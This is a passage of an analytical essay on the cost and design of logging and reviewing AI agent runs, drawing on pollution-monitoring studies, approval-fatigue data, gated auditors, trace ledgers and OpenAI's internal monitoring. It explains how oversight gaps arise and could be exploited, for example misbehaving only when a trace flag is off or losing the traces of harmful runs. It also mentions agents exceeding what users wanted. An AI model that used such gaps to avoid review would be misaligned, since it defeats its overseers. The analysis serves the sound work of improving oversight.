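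The limit is one minute because web services produce so much data. At 0.05 MB per run, the same gigabyte would hold traces of 20,000 of the clerk's payments, or 20 months' worth at 1,000 a month. If the company kept its traces long enough for suppliers to complain, it would be doing retroactive sampling with the complaint as the trigger.

Most firms probably have too few agent runs to need sampling. OpenTelemetry suggests considering it at 1,000 or more traces per second, and advises that it may not suit systems that produce tens of small traces per second or fewer. A firm with a million agent runs a month averages 0.4 per second, and would need about 26 million a month to reach ten per second. OpenTelemetry's lower threshold refers to small traces and agent traces are often large, but *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability*, a guide from the open-source machine-learning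 project MLflow, also recommends not sampling agent calls, as does Sentry.

OpenTelemetry keeps every trace by default, according to *OpenTelemetry Sampling*, a guide from the vendor Uptrace. The guide recommends that most applications start by keeping a fixed percentage of traces, and its example keeps 10%. A developer could easily copy that setting from a web service to an agent.

### When people can predict the gaps

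A random sample is unbiased only if nobody can adjust their behavior to it. Air pollution monitoring provides good evidence of what happens when people can, because satellites measure the air even when ground monitors are off.

The US Clean Air Act limits fine particles in outdoor air, and counties that exceed the limits face expensive restrictions on industry. Many monitors collect particles on filters that technicians must replace and laboratories must analyze. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has let many sites operate only every sixth day, on a calendar it publishes in advance. According to older EPA figures, a site cost about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 with daily monitoring.

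In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the air should have been equally clean on both kinds of day. But particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's average for the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it disappeared when pollution was far below the limit.

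Several checks suggest that the schedule caused the gap. Zou found no gap near monitors that ran every day, or near more than 800 sites that measured pollutants without a legal limit. At 490 sites that closed, the gap was about 2.1% while they operated and disappeared afterward, because pollution on the days that used to be monitored rose to match the other days. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to unmonitored ones.

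Local governments may have helped. On monitored days, they were 10% more likely than on other days to issue public alerts, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. The difference amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 alerts in the data. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which tend to have spare capacity and so can more easily choose when to produce.

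More frequent monitoring seems to have helped. Zou found a gap of less than 0.3% at sites that ran every third day. It was not statistically significant, although Zou did detect a response at sites far from any daily monitor. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found larger gaps in data from 2014 to 2020. Pollution was about 9% higher when every-third-day sites were offline, and 4% higher when daily sites were. Unlike Zou's satellite measurements, its pollution estimates came from a model that used monitor readings as an input, so a missing reading may have affected the estimate itself.

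The inspector general found no sign of malicious behavior at any specific site. It recommended restricting access to the schedule and regularly checking monitors against independent measurements, and the EPA agreed to both.

### When the operator controls the monitor

Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, studied pollution monitors that state and local agencies were supposed to run every day. The EPA typically lets each monitor miss up to 25% of its required data in a quarter. The agencies often forecast pollution, so they know when it is likely to be high.

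The study began with a monitor in Jersey City that stopped recording for 13 days in September 2013, when officials deliberately closed lanes to a nearby bridge, causing huge traffic jams. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. Mu and colleagues checked whether the monitor also tended to stop when the city issued pollution alerts, which it did when it expected bad air. The monitor recorded data on 88% of days away from alerts. For the 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, that share was 28.6 percentage points lower on the day of the alert and the day before.

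A drop like this could happen by chance, so the researchers moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times and looked at the week around each date. Only about 1.4% of these trials produced a change as large as the real one. They then tested 1,359 monitors across the country. Some would look suspicious by chance, but the suspicious ones clustered in 14 metropolitan areas. Monitors in counties that violated the pollution limits were 64% more likely to look suspicious than others in the same state.

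EPA officials offered the innocent explanation that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a polluted period. Mu and colleagues reply that maintenance at those times would have made the monitors miss the peaks they were supposed to measure. No one can tell from the data whether the gaps were deliberate, but they make the air look cleaner than it was either way, because the EPA ignores missing days when it calculates the averages.

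The same thing could happen with agent logs. Suppose a firm is allowed to lose up to 25% of its traces without explanation, and 2% of its runs are harmful. If it loses the traces of exactly those runs, its log will be 98% complete and contain no harmful runs. A reviewer who assumes the missing traces resemble the rest will conclude that the agents are safe.

### Letting an outsider choose

A random monitoring schedule would make the gaps unpredictable, but Zou doubts it would be practical. Technicians and laboratories need notice, and a schedule drawn up at the start of the year might leak to local polluters. Unpredictable checks are much easier with software, because a firm can record every run and let someone else choose afterward which traces to examine.

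For example, the clerk's company could send an outside auditor a daily list of its runs, with a digital fingerprint of each trace. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the trace, so any later edit would produce a different code. The auditor would then pick runs at random and ask for their traces. The company could not know during a run whether the auditor would choose it, and could not alter the trace afterward without being caught. The auditor would count any trace the company did not produce as a failure.

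In the usual form of head sampling, the trace identifier and the chosen percentage determine whether a run is recorded. Someone who knows the method and can choose the identifier can therefore make sure that a run goes unrecorded, even though the sample looks random. To prevent this, the auditor has to draw the random numbers after receiving the list of runs, or use a secret key.

This kind of check is especially good at finding missing records. If the company has lost or hidden 1% of its traces, an auditor who asks for 300 has a 95% chance of requesting at least one of them. A computer can check almost instantly that a trace exists and matches its fingerprint. Harmful runs are no easier to find, because someone still has to read the traces. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, there is only a 3% chance that the 300 traces include one. Having an outsider choose the traces at random removes bias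 from the sample, but a small sample is still likely to miss rare events.

The company could also leave a run off the list. To catch this, the auditor could start from records the company doesn't control, such as the bank's list of payments, and ask for the trace behind each selected payment. The bank's list would serve the same purpose as the satellite data in Zou's study. Emails and file changes are harder to check this way because the company often runs the systems that record them.

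Outsiders can also develop a stake in the result. Fisman, Wang and Ye's *Strategic Capture of Monitors* studies a 2016 reform in China that transferred about 1,500 air monitoring stations from local governments to six firms chosen by the central government. According to Yang (2026), who discussed the paper at a conference, local governments then gave a disproportionate share of other contracts to the firm that ran their city's monitors, and after they signed these contracts, pollution readings on the ground fell while satellite measurements stayed the same. An auditor who hopes to sell other services to the clerk's company might be lenient in a similar way, so it matters who pays the auditor as well as who draws the sample.

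### From air monitors to agents

In these studies, the gaps were largest where people had the most to lose from an accurate record and could most easily avoid one. That pattern seems likely to carry over to AI agents, but the studies don't show that firms schedule their agents' riskiest work for times when nobody is recording. They come from a setting with a public calendar and large penalties, and even there the average gap in Zou's study was only 1.6%. We can infer almost nothing about agents from the size of that effect.

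For an agent's honest mistakes, it hardly matters whether the agent can predict which runs will be kept. Expecting its trace to be discarded doesn't make an agent more likely to misread an invoice, so a firm that only wants to know how often such mistakes happen can draw its own random sample of runs and trust the result.

Predictability matters more when someone is trying to exploit the agent. With head sampling, each request usually carries a flag showing whether it is being traced, and every program that handles the request receives the flag. If another company runs one of those programs, it could set the program to misbehave only when the flag is off. This risk is theoretical, and the firm running the agent can avoid it by removing the flag before a request leaves its own systems.

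Mu and colleagues' findings are probably more relevant to firms than Zou's, because most firms keep their own logs. The team that operates an agent decides what to record, often knows when risky work is coming, and may face no penalty for a gap in the log. It might turn off tracing during a large data transfer to save money, without meaning to hide anything, and lose the records of the runs most likely to cause damage. An outsider who relies on the log therefore needs to know which traces are missing and who decided to leave them out.

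Firms may also keep sampling runs after sampling has stopped saving money. In air pollution monitoring, automatic monitors that measure particles continuously now cost an average of $22,456 a year, compared with $41,151 for monitors that use filters, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General. Yet in 2023, 193 of the 956 fine-particle sites still operated only on some days.

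## How review is rationed

A firm can record every run and keep every trace but still not know what its agents did if nobody reads the logs. At the prices given earlier, five minutes of a person's time costs 10,000 times as much as ingesting one run. Firms reduce the amount of reading by sampling, asking a person to approve only some actions, using a cheap filter to decide what deserves a careful look, or reading summaries instead of full traces. These methods all save money, but each leaves different actions unread.

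### Approving actions one at a time

If the clerk has to approve each payment before the agent sends it, the clerk can stop a bad one instead of finding out about it later. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, give a formula for what this costs. Let *a* be the cost of a decision the agent makes alone and *h* the cost of one it escalates, or passes to a person. If a case involves *T* decisions on average and the agent escalates *N* of them, the average cost per case is

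*C* = *aT* + (*h* − *a*)*N*

To find *N*, Pal and Bhattacharya add up how often a typical case reaches each situation in which the agent has to ask.

They tested the idea on a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchases, which follow each item from the order to the paid invoice. Their simulated agent learned from the earliest 80% of cases. In the remaining cases, it took the step that had been most common in the same situation. It asked a person instead if the situation was rare, a lot of money was involved, or the next step was too uncertain. They measured uncertainty in bits, where 1 bit is a choice between two equally likely steps and 2 bits is a choice between four.

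The table applies the formula to their results, assuming that a person takes one minute per decision, which costs $1, and that the agent's decisions cost one cent each. The cases in the test averaged about 5.5 decisions.

| Uncertainty the agent may accept | Decisions escalated per case | Cost per case | Cases with no wrong step by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | $3.05 | 55.6% |
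| 2 bits | 2.26 | $2.29 | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | $1.94 | 45.2% |

Nearly all of the cost is human time, so halving the price of the model would save less than two cents per case. Each additional case that goes right costs more as the rule gets stricter, about $8 when it is tightened from 2.25 bits to 2 and about $12.50 from 2 to 1.5. A firm that would lose only $10 on a bad case would stop at 2 bits, even if its suppliers lost much more.

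The simulated agent is far simpler than a language model, and "wrong" here means only that it acted differently from the company's employees, so its success rates are weak evidence about real agents. The results are more useful for showing where a firm is tempted to stop requiring approval. Relaxing the rule from 1.5 bits to 2 lets the agent act alone in 33 more situations, which make up 13.4% of decisions but occur in 69.1% of cases. Most involve creating an order, recording a delivery or recording an invoice. A company that wants uninterrupted purchases gains most by dropping approvals at these steps, but a forged invoice would enter the system at the invoice-recording step.

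### What approval is worth

These success rates also count every escalated decision as correct. Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, suggests that this assumption is very generous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

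A better test is whether people refuse an obviously dangerous command. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with such a command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

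The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic was also explaining why it wanted to replace these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the stakes were as low at the start of a session as at the end, so they can't easily explain the decline.

This kind of fatigue raises the cost of approval above the formula's estimate. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and a reviewer takes ten seconds to answer each request, at a cost of about $0.17. Answering all 10,000 costs about $1,700. The firm then pays about $9,800 for each dangerous request it stops if reviewers catch 17% of them, and about $33,000 if they catch 5%. Each extra request takes ten seconds to answer and also makes reviewers less likely to notice a problem in the requests that follow.

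Many users eventually stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work for a programming task that someone is watching on a screen, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already sent a payment.

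By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests bypassed. That month Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

Human involvement is also lower on harder tasks. In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. One reason Anthropic gives is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

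A firm could ask users to approve fewer actions, such as only the irreversible ones. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of those tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that share held for the Claude Code sessions that Min and colleagues collected, which averaged 52.4 tool calls, a user would see one request every two or three sessions instead of 52 per session. A model made the 0.8% estimate from different traffic, so the real share could be quite different. Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions, although some of those rejections must be matters of taste.

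A reviewer who was asked only about irreversible actions would still miss some of the evidence. If a forged email led the agent to change a supplier's account number in the company database, the edit could be undone, so the agent wouldn't ask. The clerk would see a request only when the payment was due, and by then the account number on the payment would match the one in the database.

### Letting a cheap filter choose

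Anthropic's automated check has two stages, and the second uses more compute. The first is a quick check that answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it blocks an action, a careful check reasons about the same material at length. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the quick check wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, and the careful check reduced this to 0.4%. The careful check was therefore needed for fewer than one action in ten.

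The careful check also released some actions that the quick check had been right to stop. In a set of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. File reads, and edits inside the user's project, skip both checks. Anthropic accepts this partly because developers can review the edits later through version control, though this only helps if they do.

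*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) puts a filter of simple rules, called a gate, in front of a model that audits agents. Some rules look at the action the agent is about to take, and others look for a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. If a rule applies, the model reads the action along with recent events in the trace. Otherwise, the action goes ahead without an audit, though the log still records it.

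A second model writes the rules. It starts with a single rule that audits every action that could change something or send information out, and then proposes revisions based on the gate's mistakes. The system keeps a revision only if it raises the score

*J* = TPR − FPR − λ × *C*/*C*₀

TPR is the share of harmful runs that the auditor flags, and FPR is the share of harmless runs that it flags. *C* is the average number of tokens used to audit a run, *C*₀ is that average under the starting rule, and λ is the weight given to token use.

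The experiment set λ to 0.1, so saving half of the original tokens would add 0.05 to a revision's score. The system would keep that revision even if detection fell by almost 5 percentage points. With λ at 0.5, it would keep the revision even if detection fell by almost 25 points.

This also determines which actions the auditor never reads. A rule that used 20% of the original tokens would have to catch more than 2% of the harmful runs to improve the score. If a kind of harm didn't appear among the examples used for tuning, a rule that looked for it would use tokens and catch nothing, so the system would score better without it. The score also gives every harmful run the same weight. A leaked customer list counts no more than a deleted test file, regardless of whether the firm or an outsider bears the loss.

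Zhang, Yang and Xu then compared the tuned gate with a model that audited every action. For the comparison, they used 149 recorded runs of office tasks that they had not used in the tuning.

| | Audit of every action | Tuned gate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs caught | 66 of 81 (81.5%) | 59 of 81 (72.8%) |
| Harmless runs flagged | 8 of 68 (11.8%) | 4 of 68 (5.9%) |
| Audits per run | 8.15 | 2.33 |
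| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |

Both detection rates are probably too high. The company that supplied the auditing model sometimes refused to process a trace because of its harmful content, and the researchers counted each refusal as a detection. Without the refusals, the gate would have caught at least 45 of the harmful runs and the full audit at least 52.

More than half of the test runs were harmful, a far higher share than an ordinary business would see. If a firm has 10,000 runs and one is harmful, then at $1 per million tokens the gate saves $332 compared with a full audit and lowers the chance of catching the harmful run by about 9 percentage points. If tokens are the only cost, the full audit is worth the extra money when the harmful run would do more than about $3,800 of damage.

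But the full audit would also produce about 590 more false alarms than the gate. Reviewing them at $5 each would cost $2,950, almost nine times as much as the tokens. With this cost included, the harmful run would have to do about $38,000 of damage to justify the full audit. This estimate is rough because the difference in false alarms comes from only four runs. In another set of runs, the tuned gate flagged 24.2% of the harmless ones.

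The full audit caught ten harmful runs that the gated system missed. In five of them, the model read the important actions but rated them as less serious than they were. In the other five, the gate skipped the action that would have revealed the harm. Two of those actions were clicks in a web browser, which the log recorded by button number instead of label, so no rule could be written to identify what the agent had clicked. A few more words in the log might have allowed a simple rule to send those clicks for review.

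### Reading a summary instead

A firm may also need to check its old runs against a new rule. After the forged invoice, for example, the clerk's company might want to know whether any agent has ever paid an account that appeared only in an email. A model would have to read every trace to find out, and read them all again for a second question.

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) proposes having a model read each trace once and write a ledger, a short factual account of what the agent did. The model writes the ledger without seeing the later questions and must not judge the agent's behavior. Another model then answers each question from the ledger alone.

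If writing a ledger takes *w* tokens, checking it takes *s* and checking the full trace takes *f*, the ledger saves tokens once the number of questions exceeds

*w*/(*f* − *s*)

On one set of test traces, answering a question took about 30,000 tokens with the full trace and 2,100 with the ledger, plus about 32,000 to write the ledger. Using the ledger therefore took slightly more tokens for one question and fewer for two or more. Eight questions took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with ledgers and 240,000 without, a saving of about 80%. On shorter traces, seven questions took a little less than half as many tokens with ledgers as without.

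At $1 per million tokens, a firm with a million of the longer runs stored would pay about $2,100 for each new question with ledgers, instead of $30,000 without them. But writing the ledgers would cost about $32,000, which would be wasted if the firm never asked a question. It could wait to write them until the first question came up, as long as it still had the full traces. Some firms wouldn't need ledgers even then. Nagarajan and colleagues found that when they asked a model ten questions in one request, reading the full trace cost about as much as using ledgers and was about as accurate.

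Surprisingly, a small model identified rule-breaking more accurately from ledgers than from full traces on four of eight sets of rules, and there was no significant difference on the other four. The researchers measured how reliably the model gave higher suspicion scores to traces that broke a rule than to traces that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For rules that combined several facts, such as whether the agent had emailed anyone the user never mentioned, the small model scored 0.777 with ledgers and 0.706 with full traces. A model more than twice its size scored 0.713 with full traces. Long traces contain a lot of irrelevant text, and a short account may make the important actions easier to find.

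Ledgers did worse when the evidence was in long files or in the wording of a message. On tasks where agents operated a computer, the score was 0.770 with ledgers and 0.896 with full traces. Full traces also did better on two rules that required judging what a message said or whether the user had asked for something. In one audit of 611 actions, the best kind of ledger listed the recipient, amount or file alongside the action only 71% of the time. A ledger of the clerk's run might well list a payment of the right amount to the right supplier but leave out the account number, or the odd wording of the email it came from.

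If the writer leaves a fact out of a ledger, every later check will miss it, and nobody can recover it if the trace is gone. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore advise firms to keep the full traces. They also recommend that a person read the full trace before making any serious decision. They did not test agents that deliberately try to mislead the writer.

Deleting the traces would save very little on storage. Replacing a 1 MB trace with a ledger of about 1,100 tokens, or roughly 5 KB, frees more than 99% of the space, but at AWS's prices that space costs less than a hundredth of a cent per year. Privacy is a better reason to delete the trace, although the ledger may also contain names, amounts and account numbers and needs the same protection.

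### How much OpenAI monitors

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a series of automated layers that review the agents its staff use. Activation probes first look for warning signs in the model's internal calculations. They are followed by a review by a model, an investigation by an agent and a further automated investigation. People then respond to what these layers find.

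The published figures on how much of the company's internal activity this system covers vary a lot depending on what is counted. In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' traffic was unmonitored, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand. The gaps were mainly in custom or local setups.

That summer, OpenAI gave two outsiders access to its code, its internal documents and about a dozen of its engineers and researchers. One worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the other for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. One of their main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' activity the system monitored as of July 21 (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

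*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal traffic for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that staff ran on the company's stronger models through its general programming interface, the estimate was between 75% and 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. Roughly 6% to 25% of those interactions may therefore have had no monitoring at all.

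The two testers also found weaknesses in the system, including one that could have let hundreds of agent actions go unmonitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but according to Cross, the testers have not verified the fixes.

OpenAI's monitoring coverage was best for Codex, a standard product that many employees used in the same way, and worse for agents that staff had built themselves. Quoting only the Codex figure would have made it seem that the company monitored almost everything. We would expect this difference if each connection to the monitoring system takes a fixed amount of setup work, because connecting one widely used product covers a lot of traffic, while each custom agent needs separate work and adds little.

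Even the 99.2% figure covers only what the automated system could read. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that people see only the interactions that appear problematic. The computing power for monitoring is also expensive, even for a company that makes its own models. In an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to its new monitoring systems and to alignment research. OpenAI could have used that capacity to train models or serve customers.

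### When everything gets reported

So far, the problem has been that reviewers read too little. But if a firm can be penalized for failing to report something, and reporting costs it almost nothing, it may send reviewers far more than they can use. Banks have had this problem for decades. American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a transaction involves money laundering or certain other crimes. A bank can be fined heavily for failing to report a criminal customer but usually faces no penalty for reporting an innocent one.

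Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) models how fines affect a bank's reports of suspicious transactions. The bank knows more than the government about which transactions look suspicious, and the government uses the bank's reports to decide what to investigate. If there is no fine for missing a launderer, the bank has no reason to watch its customers. If the fine is too high, the bank protects itself by reporting transactions that it barely suspects, and the government learns little from the reports.

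A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a report costs the bank $100 to file, and the authorities eventually discover all laundering. The bank then reports any transaction for which the chance of laundering, multiplied by the fine, exceeds $100. It has 100 transactions that each have a 50% chance of being laundering, 9,900 with a 1% chance and 90,000 with a 0.01% chance. Investigators have time for 100 reports and can't tell from a report how suspicious the bank was.

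| Fine for a missed case | Reports filed | Launderers among them | Launderers found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $500,000 | 10,000 | 149 | 1.5 |
| $5,000,000 | 100,000 | 158 | 0.2 |

The higher fines bring more launderers into the reports, but investigators find far fewer of them. Takáts recommended lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $9,900 would raise the cost of a report to $10,000. With a fine of $500,000, the bank would then report only transactions with more than a 2% chance of being laundering, and investigators would find 50 launderers again.

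Takáts argued that events in the United States fit the model. Fines had risen and banks were filing more reports, but prosecutions for money laundering had fallen. Other changes in law enforcement could also have reduced prosecutions, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

The number of reports has kept growing. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, or 12,600 a day, according to the annual review by FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects them. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017, those banks reviewed about 16 million automated alerts and filed about 640,000 reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement.

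The 4% probably understates how useful the reports are. The banks want cheaper rules, and investigators also search the database for people they already suspect, so a report that nobody read when it arrived can help them years later. An agent log is useful in the same way when a supplier complains and a reviewer goes straight to the right run. A large volume of reports does much more harm when officials have to find the bad cases themselves than when they already have a name to search for.

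AI agents could lead firms to file even more reports, because software can write one for almost nothing. If a report cost $0.10 instead of $100, a firm facing a $500,000 fine would report anything with more than a 1 in 5 million chance of being harmful. At the rates assumed in the recording rule, that would include every payment, email and file read. A model could read the reports for about what they cost to write, but it would still have to pass the serious ones to a person, and its false alarms would take up that person's time.

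The same incentives may help explain why agents ask for permission so often. A software company can expect complaints if its agent deletes a customer's files without asking, but unnecessary requests do the company little harm, since they take up the user's time. The company therefore has a reason to make its agent ask about almost everything, and the user, like an investigator with 100,000 reports, stops expecting any particular request to matter.

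## Laws that fix how much must be kept

A law can require a firm to keep records that it would otherwise drop. The clerk's company drops its email records because its customers would bear most of the loss, and a legal duty to keep them would override that choice. But someone would still have to pay for the records. The US government faced this problem after it imposed a strict logging rule on its own agencies in 2021. Most of them failed to meet the rule, and the government withdrew it in 2026.

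### The federal order of 2021

In December 2020, the public learned that foreign intruders had broken into US agencies through SolarWinds, whose network software many agencies used. The intruders had entered SolarWinds' systems in September 2019, so agencies needed records more than a year old to find out what had happened.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending, responded with memo M-21-31. The memo, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), gave agencies two years to log most of what happened on their computers and networks, including log-ins, database queries, firewall activity and changes to permissions. Agencies had to keep nearly every kind of record for 12 months in active storage, where staff could use them immediately, and then for another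 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower.

Young ranked each kind of record from 0 to 3 by its usefulness for detecting threats. The ranking determined which logs agencies had to set up first, but it made almost no difference to how long they had to keep them. Agencies had to keep the record of a security scan that found nothing wrong for 30 months, the same period as for the record of an administrator logging in.

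The main exception was for full copies of network traffic, which agencies had to keep for only 72 hours. These copies are the network equivalent of content capture, so even this strict rule preserved the content for only three days, compared with two and a half years for the bare record. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps other agencies defend their networks, later let agencies leave out encrypted traffic and make copies only at central points, according to Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023). Agencies didn't have to decrypt traffic, but those that chose to had to log the result.

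M-21-31 also required an alert and a prompt investigation whenever logging stopped unexpectedly. Such alerts would help expose convenient gaps like the ones researchers found in air pollution monitoring.

### Three agencies out of 23

The deadline for full compliance was August 2023. By then, 3 of 23 large civilian agencies had met every requirement, according to *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Another 3 had reached the basic tier, and 17 were at tier 0, which OMB called "not effective".

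These figures make the agencies' logging look worse than it was. To reach a tier, an agency and all its components had to meet every requirement in it. One official told GAO that his agency had completed 98% of the first tier's requirements and still scored zero. This test is especially hard for large agencies. If an agency has 100 systems and each has an independent 98% chance of complying, the chance that they all comply is 0.98^100, or about 13%.

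The scoring also gave agencies little reason to make partial progress. An agency that expected to miss the deadline would get the same zero whether it had logged 10% of its systems or 90%. Officials said they had improved their logging since 2021 anyway, but the tiers didn't measure by how much.

Cost was also an obstacle. Officials at 17 agencies cited a lack of funding or other resources, and 17 agencies needed more storage. One agency collected 7 terabytes of logs a day and kept them for a year. Its official estimated that full compliance would mean collecting 70 terabytes a day. If the agency kept those logs for 30 months, it would eventually hold about 64,000 terabytes instead of 2,600, or 25 times as much. At AWS's list price of $0.50 per gigabyte, ingestion alone would rise from about $1.3 million to $12.8 million a year.

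The president's 2023 budget included about $10.9 billion for civilian cybersecurity, so $12.8 million would have been roughly 0.1% of that. The government as a whole could afford the logs much more easily than the offices that had to keep them. Officials complained that two years was too short to secure the money, and one agency estimated that it would need more than nine years unless it got enough funding for contractors.

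Agencies had problems besides storage. Twelve had trouble with old systems or gaps in their technology, and eight were short of staff. One official thought the team that stores and analyzes the data would have to triple in size.

The same agencies did much better on another requirement from the same executive order, which was to install software that detects attacks on individual computers. By August 2023, 16 of the 23 had reached the target of 80% coverage. A target below 100% probably helped, and so did the $257 million CISA had set aside for this software and a related monitoring program. Installing a security product may also be easier than collecting logs from every old system, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the scoring from the effects of funding and difficulty.

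Two of the three agencies that fully met the logging rule had a head start. The Department of Agriculture was already consolidating its security centers under a 2018 order, and the Small Business Administration had begun to streamline its security services. The third, the National Science Foundation, credited close work with its logging supplier and a better license. These explanations give no reason to think that an agency starting from scratch could have fully met the rule by the two-year deadline.

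### What replaced the order

OMB rescinded M-21-31 on May 22, 2026, with immediate effect. Vought (2026) wrote in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Federal News Network reports that agencies had also come to need AI tools to make sense of the data.

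The new memo, M-26-14, replaces the long list of record types with eleven things that an agency must be able to do with its logs. These include finding out which account carried out an operation, what that account read, changed or destroyed, who gained new permissions, how an attacker got in and moved around, and how much data was affected. An agency can choose which records to keep as long as it can do all eleven things with them.

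Agencies must keep the records ready to search for six months and retrievable for a year, though retrieving them may mean restoring them from an archive. In the earlier model of discovery, with IBM's average delay of 183 days, cutting total retention from 30 months to 12 reduces the amount of stored data by 60% and lowers the share of breaches that people discover in time from 99% to 86%. That may be a sensible trade for ordinary breaches, but a year of logs would not show how an intruder got in if they had stayed hidden for nearly 400 days, as some have.

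The new scoring gives credit for partial progress. Each agency reports the percentage of its systems at each of five levels, from 0 to 4, so one bad system no longer gives the whole agency a zero. Each system is still scored the old way, by the weakest of its five elements. The table shows four of these elements, and the fifth covers protection of the logs, such as encryption.

| Level | Equipment listed in the inventory | Listed equipment with usable logs | Required events that trigger alerts | Retention |
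|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | under 50% | 6 months retrievable |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 50–70% | 12 months retrievable |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | at least 70% | 3 months searchable, 12 retrievable |
| 4 | 95% | 95% | at least 95% | 6 months searchable, 12 retrievable |

The percentages for equipment multiply, like the shares in the coverage formula. A system at Level 3 may have usable logs for only 81% of its equipment, because 10% can be missing from the inventory and another 10% of the rest can lack logs. At Level 1 the figure is 35%. The agency also decides which equipment to leave until last, and it has a strong incentive to choose whatever is hardest to connect. The old systems that caused trouble under M-21-31 could then remain unlogged while the agency gets a good score.

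The table also conflicts with the memo's own baseline. The baseline requires six months of searchable records, but Level 3 requires only three, and no deadline obliges an agency to reach Level 4. An agency could meet every score the memo requires and still break the six-month rule. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) advises agencies to design for the baseline instead of the score. Barmettler's company sells help with compliance, but the reading is correct, since both numbers are in the memo. The baseline also calls for logs that support alerts on all the listed activities, but Level 3 requires alerts for only 70% of them.

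An investigator with three months of searchable records instead of six can still get the older records from the archive, but it takes longer. The difference matters more for routine monitoring, because software that scans only those three months can't find a slow attack that began four months ago.

### Rescinding first and explaining later

M-26-14 left much of the detail to CISA, which had 90 days to write a guide called the Logging Reference Architecture. In CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, said it was "not ideal" to leave agencies with nothing until the guide came out. He expected the gap to give them a reason not to budget for logging for six months or more, and thought OMB could have released the memo and the guide together.

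Leiserson worked on cybersecurity in the Biden administration, which issued the old rule, but the dates support his point. *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CISA published the guide on August 20 and that agencies' logging plans were due on November 18. The November deadline came 180 days after OMB withdrew the old rule. Agencies must bring their systems to Level 1 by December 18, 2026, Level 2 by February 16, 2027, and Level 3 by July 6, 2027.

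The defense of the new memo is that the old one wasn't working. An executive at Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, told CyberScoop that the change lets agencies suit their logging to their own missions. An agency at tier 0 with no prospect of reaching tier 1 may have lost little when the rule disappeared, but one halfway through buying storage had more to lose, because its managers could no longer cite a binding requirement when they asked for the rest of the money.

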